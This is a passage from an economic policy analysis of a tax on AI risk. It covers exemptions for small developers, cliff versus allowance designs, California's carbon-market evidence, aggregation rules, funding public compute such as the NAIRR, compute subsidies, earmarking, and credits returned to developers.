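A tax on risk would do better to exempt a developer only if both its sales and its compute are small. A laboratory with no sales but a lot of compute would then owe tax. A company with large sales that only refines other people's models would also owe tax, but not much, because it uses little compute. The rule would still exempt a small company with a cheap, capable copy of a larger model, because no measure of the company's size would detect the copy.

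### What an exemption saves

Collecting a small developer's tax may cost more than the tax is worth to society. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Does Size Matter?*, the legal scholar C. Steven Bradford reviewed studies of regulatory costs and found economies of scale in compliance, particularly when a rule imposes fixed costs.

In the running example, the entrant uses 100 units under a $1 tax and spends $20 on compliance. Suppose it would use 130 units without the tax. The $100 it pays in tax moves money from the developer to the government, so society neither gains nor loses. The benefit of the tax is that the entrant doesn't use the other 30 units. Each would earn the entrant between nothing and $1 and do $1 of harm. If the earnings are spread evenly over that range, each unit would leave society 50 cents worse off on average, or $15 in all. The tax therefore prevents a $15 loss at a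 cost of $20, so an exemption is $5 better. The loss would equal the compliance cost if the entrant would use 140 units without the tax, and above that the tax is worth collecting.

The break-even point falls quickly as harm rises. At $5 of harm a unit and a $5 tax, each extra unit costs society $2.50 on average, so it takes only eight of them to outweigh the $20. The entrant would also cut its output more under a $5 tax than under a $1 tax. An exemption that makes sense for mild harms may therefore be a mistake for serious ones, even though the small firm's paperwork is the same.

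The government has collection costs too. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) models a revenue-raising tax when the government spends a fixed amount on each firm it taxes. Tax payments are often very concentrated. In Kenya, for example, 0.4 percent of business taxpayers pay 61 percent of the total. Exempting small firms can therefore save a lot of administration and lose little revenue. If the government taxes every firm, the optimal policy in the model also charges each one a flat fee equal to the cost of collecting from it, which would add to the burden on entrants.

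Dharmapala and colleagues also find that a very low threshold is worse than none. If the threshold is below the size of almost every firm, the only firms that use it are those that shrink to qualify. These firms lose about as much profit as they save in tax, and the government loses their payments. To be better than no exemption, an exemption has to include firms that would be small anyway. The paper's model does not include external harm, so it does not show how large an exemption from a corrective tax should be.

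### Why a higher threshold can help or hurt

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, does include external harm in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), which analyses a regulation that makes firms use a safer method of production. The method has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and it reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm from each unit. Firms whose output is at or below a threshold are exempt. Firms differ in efficiency, which the government can't observe, and the more efficient ones want to produce more.

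The threshold divides firms into three groups. The least efficient firms would produce less than the threshold anyway, so they operate as if there were no regulation, though some could not have afforded to comply with it. Firms in the middle would produce more without the regulation, but they stay exactly at the threshold because the profit from a little more output would not cover the cost of complying. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply, because the profit from their extra output is worth more than the exemption.

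Now suppose the government raises the threshold by one unit. Nothing changes for firms already below it. Each firm at the threshold produces one more unit, and some firms above it now find the exemption worthwhile and cut their output to qualify.

Firms that newly shrink to the threshold may do more harm or less, because they make fewer units but each unit is more dangerous. Suppose a regulated firm makes 300 units that each do 50 cents of harm, or $150 in total. If it drops to a threshold of 120 units and stops using the safer method, each unit does $1 of harm and the total falls to $120. If the threshold is 200 units, the total rises to $200. The extra unit from each firm already at the threshold could also be a net gain or a net loss, because the firm profits from it while outsiders bear the harm.

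The two effects can be written as one equation. Let E be the threshold, h_N the harm from an exempt unit and h_R the harm from a regulated one. If m firms drop to the threshold from an output of q_R each, the change in social welfare is approximately

m(h_R q_R − h_N E) + the sum of (p − c_j − h_N) over the firms already at the threshold,

where p is the price of a unit and c_j is what it costs firm j to make one more. Either part can be positive or negative.

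Compliance costs are the usual reason for exemptions, but they do not appear in the equation. This is because a firm about to drop to the threshold is indifferent between the two sizes, so the compliance costs it would save equal the profit it would give up. It gains only if the threshold rises further, letting it grow back towards the size it wanted. Compliance costs also affect which firms are close to dropping. But Kaplow finds that higher costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold, and that the best threshold can be zero however expensive the regulation is, if exempt output is harmful enough.

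Exempt firms can do a disproportionate share of the harm because they do not use the safer method, which makes each unit they produce more harmful, and because the exemption shifts business to them. Kaplow cites evidence from Becker and Henderson that American production shifted to new, small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. China decided to shut down small businesses that were responsible for a vastly disproportionate amount of water pollution.

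In Kaplow's model, a threshold can also be useful even if no firm is ever regulated. If compliance is very expensive, firms that would have been larger all stay at the threshold, and their lower output does less harm. Similarly, an exemption from an AI tax could act as a limit on compute if the rate above the threshold were too high for anyone to pay. A government may want such a limit, but it would be better to debate it openly as one.

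In the basic model, large regulated firms don't pay for the harm that remains after they comply, so society can gain when one of them shrinks. Kaplow notes that a corrective tax on their output reduces this gain. If the tax equals the harm, the gain disappears. A developer that cuts its compute to a threshold of 150 units to escape a $1 tax leaves society $150 worse off, because it stops paying for the $1 of harm that each of those units does.

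If the tax is well below the harm, the ambiguity returns. Suppose each unit does $3 of harm and the tax is only $1. A developer that drops from q units to 150 removes 2q dollars of harm it was not paying for and adds $450, so society gains if q was above 225. A low tax can therefore make bunching useful, though only because the tax is doing too little to begin with. (If the government could tax exempt and regulated output at separate rates, each equal to its harm, it could even make the safer method voluntary, according to Kaplow's earlier draft, *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes* (2013).)

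### Cliffs and the missing middle

In a whole-base schedule, where one rate applies to all of a developer's compute, a cliff is a step up from a rate of zero. Suppose the government exempts developers with up to 150 units of compute and charges larger ones $1 on every unit. A developer with 150 units pays nothing, but one with 151 units owes $151 in tax and spends $20 on compliance. Only $1 of that $171 is for the harm from the extra unit, and the other $170 is the added cost of crossing the threshold.

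An allowance exempts every developer's first 150 units and taxes only the excess, so it is a bracketed schedule with a zero rate in the first bracket. The table gives each developer's combined tax and compliance cost, assuming that a developer who owes no tax has no compliance cost.

| Units of compute | No exemption | Cliff at 150 units | Allowance of 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $0 | $0 |
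| 150 | $170 | $0 | $0 |
| 151 | $171 | $171 | $21 |
| 300 | $320 | $320 | $170 |
| 1,000 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $870 |

Suppose a developer earns $1.30 a unit before tax. At 150 units it keeps $195. Above the cliff it keeps 30 cents a unit, less the $20, so it needs at least 717 units to keep more than $195. No developer with these earnings would choose a size between 151 and 716 units.

Dharmapala and colleagues call this gap the "missing middle", a term for the pattern observed in many developing countries, which have numerous small firms, a few large ones and not much in between. They prove that whenever firms use such an exemption, there is a range of sizes that no firm chooses. They do not claim that taxes explain the gaps in actual countries, but they cite studies in which thresholds affected firms' size. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 that favoured firms with sales of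 up to 500 million yen, firms clustered just below that amount. In Italy, where employment protection is stricter for firms with more than 15 employees, firms near the threshold grow more slowly.

A missing middle would be a serious problem for an AI tax whose exemption is meant to protect competition. A developer with 50 units is no threat to an incumbent with 1,000, but one with 400 may become a threat, and the cliff would make that size unprofitable. The market could end up with many tiny developers and the same few large incumbents.

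The allowance closes most of the gap. A developer earning $1.30 a unit would make more profit at 217 units than at 150. The remaining gap comes entirely from the $20 of compliance costs that begin at the threshold, and the government could reduce it by letting developers slightly above 150 units file a simpler return. Oumarou calls the same design for a carbon price a "partial exemption" in *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics*.

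The disadvantage is that the allowance also goes to developers that don't need it. The incumbent's bill falls from $1,020 to $870. It still pays $1 for its next unit, as it did under the 50-cent bracket, but the government loses $150 of revenue for every large developer. The saving per unit shrinks gradually as a developer grows, from 50 cents for a developer with 300 units to 15 cents for the incumbent.

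A government could recover the money by withdrawing the allowance from the largest developers, but this would act as an extra tax on growth. If the allowance shrank from 150 units to nothing as a developer grew from 500 to 800 units, each unit in that range would add $1.50 in tax but only $1 of harm. The old British relief for small brewers had the same flaw between 30,000 and 60,000 hectolitres. Since the allowance is a small sum for a large developer, it is probably better to let every developer keep it.

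Neither design charges a developer with 100 units for its next unit, so the developer will use compute that earns it almost nothing and does $1 of harm. The 50-cent bracket is better in that respect, but it brings back the paperwork.

### Evidence from California's carbon market

California's 25,000-tonne exemption creates a cliff because, according to Oumarou, a facility that emits more than that pays for all of its emissions. The average permit price rose from $10 to $22 over the period Oumarou studied. At $22, crossing the threshold adds $550,000 to a facility's bill, less the value of any free permits it receives.

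Oumarou uses the annual emissions that facilities reported to the state from 2008 to 2021, which include several years before the market's rules took effect in 2012 and 2013. On average, about 40 percent of facilities were below the threshold, and they produced 1.12 percent of emissions. The share of facilities below the threshold rose by more than 10 percentage points in 2012 alone. By 2020, half of facilities were below it, but they still produced only 1.5 percent of emissions.

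Oumarou compares the distributions of emissions in 2011 and 2013 to find out whether facilities were avoiding the threshold. In 2013, there are more facilities just below 25,000 tonnes and a sharp drop at the threshold. The cluster disappears when Oumarou excludes facilities that opened after 2011. This is probably because a new facility can choose its size and equipment with the threshold in mind, while an established one would have to replace equipment it has already bought. AI developers might respond faster than either kind of facility, because they plan new training runs every few months and can choose a different size each time.

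The evidence for bunching is weaker than the comparison suggests. Oumarou also tests for a break at the threshold in each year from 2013 to 2021. The break is significant in four of the nine years, and in only two at the usual 5 percent level. There is no significant break in 2013, the year used in the comparison. New facilities emitted about 43 percent less than established ones in the same sector and city, but new facilities are often small even without a threshold. The exemption plausibly influenced new entrants, but the data do not establish how many.

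Oumarou estimates the cost of the exemption with a model of California's economy. In the model, removing the exemption and lowering the carbon price to keep total emissions the same raises output by 0.05 percent. The productivity gain of 0.2 percent mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, but the gain in its detailed results is 0.02 percent. Even the smaller figure is a rough estimate, because the model understates how concentrated emissions are. The largest fifth of emitters produce 92 percent of emissions in the data but 44 percent in the model.

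California's cliff therefore did little damage. A cliff in an AI tax might also do little damage if the largest developers use nearly all the compute. But in a carbon market, a facility's share of emissions is also its share of the harm. A small developer's share of compute may be much less than its share of the harm if it distils a capable model from a larger one. The same may be true if small developers take less care, though whether they do needs separate evidence.

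### Splitting companies and sharing compute

Dharmapala and colleagues assume that firms cannot divide themselves to avoid tax, but real companies can. Under the allowance in the example, the incumbent could divide its 1,000 units among seven subsidiaries, six with 150 units and one with 100, and owe nothing instead of $870. Under the cliff, the same split would save it $1,020. Splitting would be hard for a company training a single model, because the subsidiaries would have to work as one team. It would be easy for a company that trains many separate models, and one subsidiary could also do the initial training of a model while another refined it.

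Legislators usually respond with aggregation rules, which count related companies as one. The Sanders bill borrows such a rule for its $200 million threshold from section 52 of the tax code, which treats businesses under common control as a single employer. Common control generally means that one owner holds more than half of each business. The bill also treats buildings on adjacent or connected sites as one data centre if the same company or commonly controlled companies own or operate them. A similar rule would address the Wyoming legislator's question about whether companies would keep each building under one acre.

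Aggregation matters especially under the Sanders bill because crossing its threshold costs a company's owners so much. A company with more than $200 million of AI receipts must issue new shares to the government until the Treasury holds half of its equity. If the company is worth $4 billion, its owners lose about $2 billion when receipts pass the threshold. Whenever it issues more shares after that, it must issue an equal number to the Treasury. A start-up that depends on investors would have to do this each time it sold them shares, while an incumbent that funds its growth from profits would have less need to issue shares. The bill could therefore favor the incumbents it is meant to restrain over companies just above the threshold.

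The House draft has two gaps that a company could exploit. It adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, but it does not expressly add their compute. If one affiliate trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another refined it with 2 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26, but the companies could argue that neither had trained a frontier model. The draft also defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or stands in a similar relation to it. Read literally, this definition might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Drafters could fix both with a few words.

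Aggregation rules can also be too broad. If a venture capital fund owned more than half of each of three start-ups, a strict rule might tax each one as part of a large group, even if they shared no staff, compute or technology. The rule could reduce this risk by counting commonly owned companies together only if they share compute or models.

Partnerships with cloud companies are harder to deal with, because the cloud company need not control the developer. Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up 1,000 units of compute in exchange for 30 percent of its shares and the exclusive right to sell its model. The start-up has almost no revenue, and a 50 percent ownership test does not link it to the cloud company, so it is exempt under a revenue threshold. The cloud company gets a model that it would have paid $1,000 in tax to train itself.

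A compute threshold would catch this arrangement as long as the start-up had to count all the compute it used, whoever paid for it. But the partners could spread the work over several start-ups, each just below the threshold. The government could respond by counting compute as the cloud company's own when the company supplies it in return for shares or exclusive rights. An ordinary start-up that rents compute at the market price would keep its exemption.

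Under the Wyden staff's plan, a small local data-centre operator loses its exemption if it sells services to a hyperscaler, whether or not the hyperscaler owns any part of it. The rule depends on who uses the computing power, which for AI partnerships is often more informative than who owns the company. But it would need exceptions, because an operator could otherwise lose its whole exemption by selling a hyperscaler a trivial amount of capacity, which would create another cliff.

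## Spending the revenue on public computing power

A government can also help entrants by taxing every developer for the harm of its next unit and spending the money on public compute for researchers and small developers. This is a form of revenue recycling, which means spending or returning the money from a corrective tax for a stated purpose. Unlike an exemption, public compute can lower an entrant's costs without reducing anyone's tax. It also gives a start-up an alternative to a cloud company that wants shares in return for computing power.

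No AI tax funds public computing power in the United States, but revenue from one could expand a small existing federal programme.

### The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data, AI models and training. It grew out of a 2020 law that required the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the White House science office to set up a task force. NSF's list of members includes academics, officials and a Google Cloud executive. The task force finished its report in early 2023, and that October President Biden gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which it launched in January 2024. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot kept running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at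 bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making it a permanent part of its work, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Nvidia says their subjects range from protein prediction to managing disease outbreaks. The pilot began with six national supercomputers, two of them at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to TACC (2024). Private companies supplied much of the rest. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million, mostly in free use of its models for research on safety and on AI's effects on society. Anthropic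 offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. NSF gives dollar values for seven of the contributions, which total about $57 million, so Nvidia and Microsoft account for nearly nine-tenths of that amount. The donors can stop giving at any time, which is one argument for replacing their gifts with tax money.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with its Texas counterpart. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the operations centre will run a national web portal, coordinate the suppliers and help users. It will not buy physical infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals. The $7 million a year therefore pays for coordination, and the compute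 must be funded or supplied separately.

A second programme has the same gap. NSF plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional "AI infrastructure hubs", but it intends this money for coordination, technical staff and training, while states, universities, companies and charities provide the machines. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) set 4 November as the deadline for the first proposals.

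The CREATE AI Act (S.4441), which two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced in 2026, would establish the NAIRR in statute. As of September, the programme still lacked permanent status, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the House draft on frontier developers, leads the companion bill with Don Beyer, a Democrat. The NAIRR would offer computing power, access to AI models, curated datasets, training and places to test AI systems. The bill's sponsors talk mainly about researchers, teachers and students. Senator Cory Booker, for example, said it would equip "universities, nonprofits and researchers". NSF says the next phase of the NAIRR should also open a path for start-ups and small businesses. Eligibility matters because a programme that serves only universities can help entrants only indirectly.

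The name "NAIRR Super Intelligence Infrastructure for Science" appeared in November 2026. A press release from the chip company SambaNova, *$5 million NSF award supports expansion of Sagebrush* (2026), describes this infrastructure as a national initiative to broaden access to AI research. It is probably the NAIRR, or part of it, under a new name. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NSF's *Super Intelligence* says the agency is updating its communications to comply. The order leaves the government's legal definition of AI unchanged, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new name is therefore no sign that the NAIRR has acquired more powerful computers.

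### What a levy could raise

The task force's final report gives the usual estimate for a full-scale NAIRR, $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. That is 1.7 times the fiscal 2025 figure of $249 million that NSF (2026) reports for its entire Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds research computing.

A full-scale NAIRR would cost 0.06 percent of the about $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). A levy of 0.1 percent on that investment would raise $725 million, which is $292 million more than the full NAIRR needs, though an American levy might raise less because some of the investment is abroad or has little to do with AI. The electricity tax that Representative Salinas proposes would raise four times what the NAIRR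 needs, by her estimate.

But a 0.1 percent levy would do almost nothing to reduce risk. If a unit of compute costs $2 and causes $1 of harm, as the examples below assume, the corrective tax is 50 percent of the price, or 500 times the levy. Public compute would need only a small part of the revenue from a corrective tax on AI risk, at least while developers keep using a lot of compute.

### How public compute could weaken incumbents

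The most certain result of spending on public computing power is trained people. Stanzione (2026) reports in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* that the Texas centre he directs has had more than 120,000 users since 2001, over 100,000 of them students. An entrant gains if it can hire engineers who have already run large computing jobs. But incumbents can hire the same engineers and will often pay them more, so training could lower costs across the industry without changing who leads it. Stanzione's figures cover every kind of scientific computing and give little information about where the students went to work.

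Independent research is more directly connected to a tax on risk, because nobody knows the marginal harm that the rate should match. Developers have the best information about their own models and a financial interest in a low estimate. Researchers who can test large models without a developer's help could improve the estimate, and so the tax. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project on the security of AI coding assistants and another, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets researchers study the inner workings of large open models. Such research weakens an incumbent's control over what the public knows about its products. Research on making models more capable is less likely to help entrants, because the company with the most compute can get the most out of a better published training method.

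Anybody can download the parameters of an open model, so entrants can build on one instead of renting an incumbent's model. Public compute can help train and run open models. As part of the pilot, a partner offered 100,000 GPU-hours to a community effort to train an open model for science. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.) Almost everything the Texas centre runs is open source, according to SambaNova's *How TACC Runs On-Premises AI Research on SambaStack*. Cheap access to open models could take customers from incumbents, particularly for tasks that do not need the best model. It could also give a capable model to people who would misuse it, so a government may want to attach safety conditions to the compute.

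Small firms could also use public compute themselves, and some already do. Stanzione mentions a number of start-ups among the Texas centre's users, and says that large companies mainly come to try out new technology. The centre's next supercomputer, Horizon, will serve 10,000 to 15,000 users a year, including some from industry, and peer reviewers will decide who gets time on it, according to TACC's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation's Leading Scientists* (2025). Peer review is a good way to choose between research proposals, but it suits start-ups less well, since they may need compute at short notice and may not want to describe their products to academic reviewers.

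The price small firms pay for public computing power matters as much as whether they qualify for it. Suppose a unit of compute rents for $2 and does $1 of harm, so a developer pays $3 under a corrective tax. If the government gives a start-up as many free units as it wants, the start-up will use even a unit worth only 10 cents to it, although that unit costs society $3. Benefits to other people, such as published research, would have to be worth at least $2.90 to justify that use.

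A fixed free allocation avoids most of this waste. If the entrant would buy 100 units anyway and the government gives it 40, it saves $120 and still pays $3 for its next unit, just as if it had received the $120 in cash. Offsetting the tax's own bias takes even fewer units. In the running example, the entrant's compliance cost leaves it $18 worse off than if it paid the incumbent's $1.02 a unit, so six free units worth $3 each would be enough. Giving more would subsidise competition in general, which may be sensible but needs its own justification.

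### Whether it could produce a frontier competitor

NSF does not expect to reach the frontier. In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, then head of its computer science directorate, said there would be capabilities at the very highest end "that NSF will be priced out of", according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. The agency aims to provide broad access to "that next level down", where she thinks newer and more disruptive ideas can be tested. She said researchers still need to be within "shooting distance" of the top, because otherwise they have no way to take a good idea from a test to a large system.

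The smallest allocation from Nvidia's cloud contribution to the pilot provides roughly one three-thousandth of the computing power needed for a frontier training run. The House draft's threshold for a frontier developer is a run of 10^26 operations. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves, and rents for $2 an hour, such a run takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs $139 million. Nvidia's contribution gives each project at least four of its DGX machines, which have eight GPUs each, for at least a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours.

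A full-scale NAIRR would have more to distribute, but it would also have many users. If it split its whole $433 million evenly among the 800 projects the pilot has supported, each would get about $540,000.

The programme could instead put everything into one model a year. If 90 percent of the cost came before the final run, the upper end of Appenzeller and Perault's estimate, $43 million would be left for the run itself, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold for its strictest rules but less than a third of the House draft's. The leading companies' newest runs are probably well beyond both thresholds. Reaching 10^26 operations, with the experiments included, would cost about $1.4 billion a year, which a 0.2 percent levy on the four companies' investment would cover.

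So money alone does not rule out a public model somewhere near the frontier, but the programme's purpose of serving hundreds of research teams does, and so does its electricity supply. The Texas centre's largest supercomputers draw up to 15 megawatts, while Salinas's revenue estimate implies that the data centres she would tax draw about 20,000 megawatts on average. A serious public competitor would need its own data centre, a permanent staff and a budget that grew as fast as the industry's. The four companies planned to invest 77 percent more in 2026 than in 2025.

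It is also doubtful that a tax on AI risk should pay for a public model. If the first company to train a new generation of model adds the most danger, as the commenter on *Data taxation* argued, a public model one generation behind would add relatively little danger, but one that took the lead would add to the harm the tax exists to reduce.

A more realistic hope is that public compute helps a few start-ups attract private investment. Many would then need a hundred times as much compute, which the cloud providers are best able to supply. A start-up that succeeds with public help may well end up in an exclusive partnership with an incumbent.

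### When compute subsidies repay their cost

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) ask whether a compute subsidy is worth its cost to consumers. In their model, one large company owns a general-purpose AI model and two smaller firms fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) for their own customers, as the legal-technology firms Harvey and Thomson Reuters have done with OpenAI's models.

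The large company, or provider, first sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for each use of the finished model. Each smaller firm then chooses how much data, V, to fine-tune with, and each unit of data raises its product's quality by one unit. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F V² in compute and the firm c_V V² in cleaning and preparing the data. Both costs rise faster than the amount of data because each additional unit is harder to process. Finally, the two firms set their prices, and customers buy more when quality is higher or the price is lower.

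A subsidy pays a share of the provider's compute cost. The provider then cuts its price for fine-tuning, so the smaller firms use more data and their products improve. Qian and colleagues prove that consumers always gain, but the gain exceeds the government's spending only if c_F + 2c_V, a combined measure of compute and data costs, is below a certain level. If data is expensive to prepare, firms use little more of it when compute gets cheaper, and if compute is expensive, the provider keeps its price high even with the subsidy.

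The result is easiest to see if the two firms serve separate customers, so that neither affects the other's sales. Let K = c_F + 2c_V, and let the original model's quality be zero. Each firm then uses V = 1/(4K − 2) units of data and sells KV products, and its customers gain (KV)²/2 from buying them. A small subsidy s on each unit of V² lowers K by s. This raises the customers' gain by 2Ks/(4K − 2)³ and costs the government s/(4K − 2)². The increase in the customers' gain exceeds the government's spending only when K is below 1.

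The table applies these formulas to larger subsidies, with a data cost (c_V) of 0.3 throughout. K is 0.8 in the middle column and 1.2 in the last.

| Share of compute cost the government pays | Consumers' gain per $100 spent, compute cost 0.2 | Consumers' gain per $100 spent, compute cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $115 | $68 |
| 50% | $103 | $57 |
| 75% | $88 | $42 |

Even when compute is cheap, an overly generous subsidy wastes money because firms keep fine-tuning after the improvement is no longer worth the cost. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. They also expect subsidies to become more worthwhile over time as compute costs fall.

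The government's $100 also raises profits, mostly the provider's. With a 30 percent subsidy and cheap compute, the provider earns about $80 more and the two smaller firms earn $30 more between them. This is a poor result for a government that wants to weaken incumbents. It happens because, in this design, the smaller firms can fine-tune only on the provider's computers. Public machines running open models would not pass the money through an incumbent in the same way.

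Qian and colleagues use a strict test, calling a subsidy cost-effective only if consumers alone gain more than it costs. If the government counts everybody's gains, including profits, a 30 percent subsidy produces about $155 in gains for every $100 spent, even when compute is expensive. But the model leaves out external harm, so all extra fine-tuning counts as a benefit, even when the result is a better tool for fraud.

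Chinese cities already run subsidies of this kind. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) and covers up to 30 percent of a company's computing costs. Shenzhen sets aside 500 million yuan and covers up to 50 percent, and Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. Companies can use the subsidies for commercial products, which makes them more useful to a start-up than the NAIRR, whose users are mostly academics. Their weakness is that a firm that spends ten times as much on compute receives ten times as much money, unless the city caps each award. The NAIRR allocates compute to projects, so a large developer has no automatic claim on it.

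A percentage subsidy also works against a corrective tax. If a unit rents for $2 before a $1 tax, Beijing's maximum rate would refund 60 cents of the rent, leaving the developer paying 40 cents more than the market price. Shenzhen's would refund $1 and cancel the tax. Cheaper compute may also speed up a race between developers, and formal models of such races address this question.

### Who receives the money

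Much of the money for public compute goes to companies that sell computing power, including some incumbents that paid the tax. If the government spent the whole $725 million on cloud credits from the taxed companies, and they kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, they would recover about $218 million. The tax would still discourage harm, because a company's sales to the government would not depend on how much compute it used for its own models. But a taxed developer without a cloud business would recover nothing, so the arrangement could favour some incumbents over smaller rivals.

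Chip makers benefit too. In October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) pledged $1 billion to American science over five years, including support for universities and for cloud companies that do government work. That averages $200 million a year, nearly half the estimated annual cost of a full NAIRR. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) points out that the pledge also ensures that the next generation of scientists will work mainly with NVIDIA's hardware and software. Students who learn on one company's chips have a reason to keep using them, and a new AI developer that hires them will find it harder to switch to a cheaper supplier.

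Public purchasing can also help smaller chip companies compete, depending on what the government buys. NSF recently awarded $5 million to expand an AI system at the Texas centre, including $3.5 million for hardware. SambaNova, a much smaller company than Nvidia, is supplying the chips. Regular purchases like this could keep alternative suppliers in business, though researchers would have to adapt their software to each new type of chip.

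Public purchases may not increase the total supply of compute. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that the clouds were "sold out". While chips are that scarce, any GPUs the government buys for researchers are ones that other buyers would have had, and the extra demand raises the price for everyone. This would hardly affect an incumbent with long-term contracts or its own data centres, but a start-up that rents by the hour and does not qualify for public compute would pay more, even though the programme is meant to help firms like it.

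### Relying on a tax that is supposed to shrink

Earmarking means reserving the revenue from a particular tax for a particular use. A corrective tax is an awkward source of money for a permanent programme, because its base shrinks as it discourages the activity it taxes.

In the exemption example, a $1 tax reduced the entrant's compute from 130 units to 100. If the incumbent responds in the same proportion, and each further dollar of tax has the same effect as the first, the two developers together would use 1,430 units without a tax and 330 fewer for each dollar of tax.

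| Tax per unit | Units used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,100 | $1,100 |
| $2 | 770 | $1,540 |
| $3 | 440 | $1,320 |
| $4 | 110 | $440 |

If the estimated harm rises from $2 a unit to $4, the government should double the tax, but doing so cuts the budget for public compute by 71 percent. Researchers would lose much of their computing power just as the government concluded that AI was more dangerous than it had thought, when it would most want independent tests. Supporters of public compute would then have reason to oppose the higher rate, and the agency running the programme might oppose it too.

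The amount the tax raises also has no connection to the amount the government should spend on public compute, which depends on what the research and competition are worth. Raising $50 billion would not make a $50 billion NAIRR a good idea. Congress could reduce both problems by putting the revenue into a reserve and paying out a fixed amount each year. It could also spend the revenue on one-time purchases, such as buildings and power connections, and pay for staff from ordinary budgets. Computers are less suitable because they go out of date within a few years.

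The main argument for earmarking is political. Guaranteed funding would protect the NAIRR better than donations and temporary awards do, and voters may accept a tax more readily if they can see what it pays for. But earmarked money can replace existing spending instead of adding to it. NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI. If a levy raised $725 million for public compute and Congress then cut that $700 million, researchers would gain only $25 million.

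The risk is real, since research funding has already proved easy to cut. NSF has cancelled many grants since April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. Congress could adopt a maintenance-of-effort rule, which would release the earmarked money only in years when NSF's other AI spending stayed at or above its previous level. The rule would make cuts harder to hide, but a later Congress could repeal it in the same bill that made the cuts.

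## Returning the revenue to developers as credits and rebates

A government can also return the revenue to the developers that paid the tax. If every developer receives the same sum regardless of what it does, the tax on its next unit of compute does not change. If a developer's share rises with its sales, it gets back part of the tax on its own growth, so the tax discourages that growth less.

### An equal credit for every developer

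In the running example, the incumbent pays $1.02 a unit and the entrant $1.20, because each spends $20 on compliance. A $20 credit for every developer removes the difference. The incumbent's total falls to $1,000 for 1,000 units and the entrant's to $100 for 100 units, so both pay $1.00 a unit. Each still pays $1 for its next unit, equal to the harm that unit does. The two credits cost the government $40 of its $1,100 in revenue.

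A slightly larger credit would also cover the entrant's higher cost of finance. At the earlier financing rates of 15 percent for the entrant and 5 percent for the incumbent, the tax and compliance cost together come to $1.35 a unit for the entrant and $1.07 for the incumbent. If the government pays each developer a credit of about $27 when the tax is due, both costs fall to $1.04 a unit. If it pays a year later, when sales begin, the credit would have to be about $31, because the developers would have financed the whole tax for that year. If the tax doubled to $2, the credit paid at the start would have to be about $36, because the cost of financing the tax rises with the tax rate but the compliance cost does not.

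The credit has to be the same for every developer, or at least not depend on a developer's past activity. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, describe proposals to refund emission payments according to what each firm emitted in a base year. Like an equal credit, this refund doesn't lower the tax on an additional unit of emissions, because firms can't change their past emissions. But an AI developer that did not exist in the base year would get nothing.

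A credit is refundable if the government pays out any part of it that exceeds the tax owed. For example, a developer with 10 units might owe $10 in tax, spend $20 on compliance and get a credit for the full $20. If the credit is refundable, the developer's total cost is $10, or $1 a unit. If it is non-refundable, it only cancels the $10 of tax, so the developer still pays $20, or $2 a unit. It would owe no tax on further units until it reached 20, so below that size the credit works like a tax-free allowance.

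Refundability matters much more if Congress sets the credit against the corporate income tax instead of the risk tax. Unprofitable developers such as OpenAI could not use a non-refundable credit for now, while Alphabet or Microsoft could use all of it, so the credit would widen the gap it was supposed to close.

However, a refundable credit pays people to file. A hobbyist who uses one unit and can complete the return for $5 owes $1, receives $20 and keeps $14. A hundred such hobbyists would collect $2,000, which is more than the two developers pay in tax. A large company could do the same with subsidiaries that share one accounting department, unless the law counted them as a single developer. A credit as small as $20 should probably only reduce the risk tax a developer owes and not be refundable, though each of the smallest developers would then pay nothing for up to $20 of harm.

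### Sweden's refunded charge on nitrogen oxides

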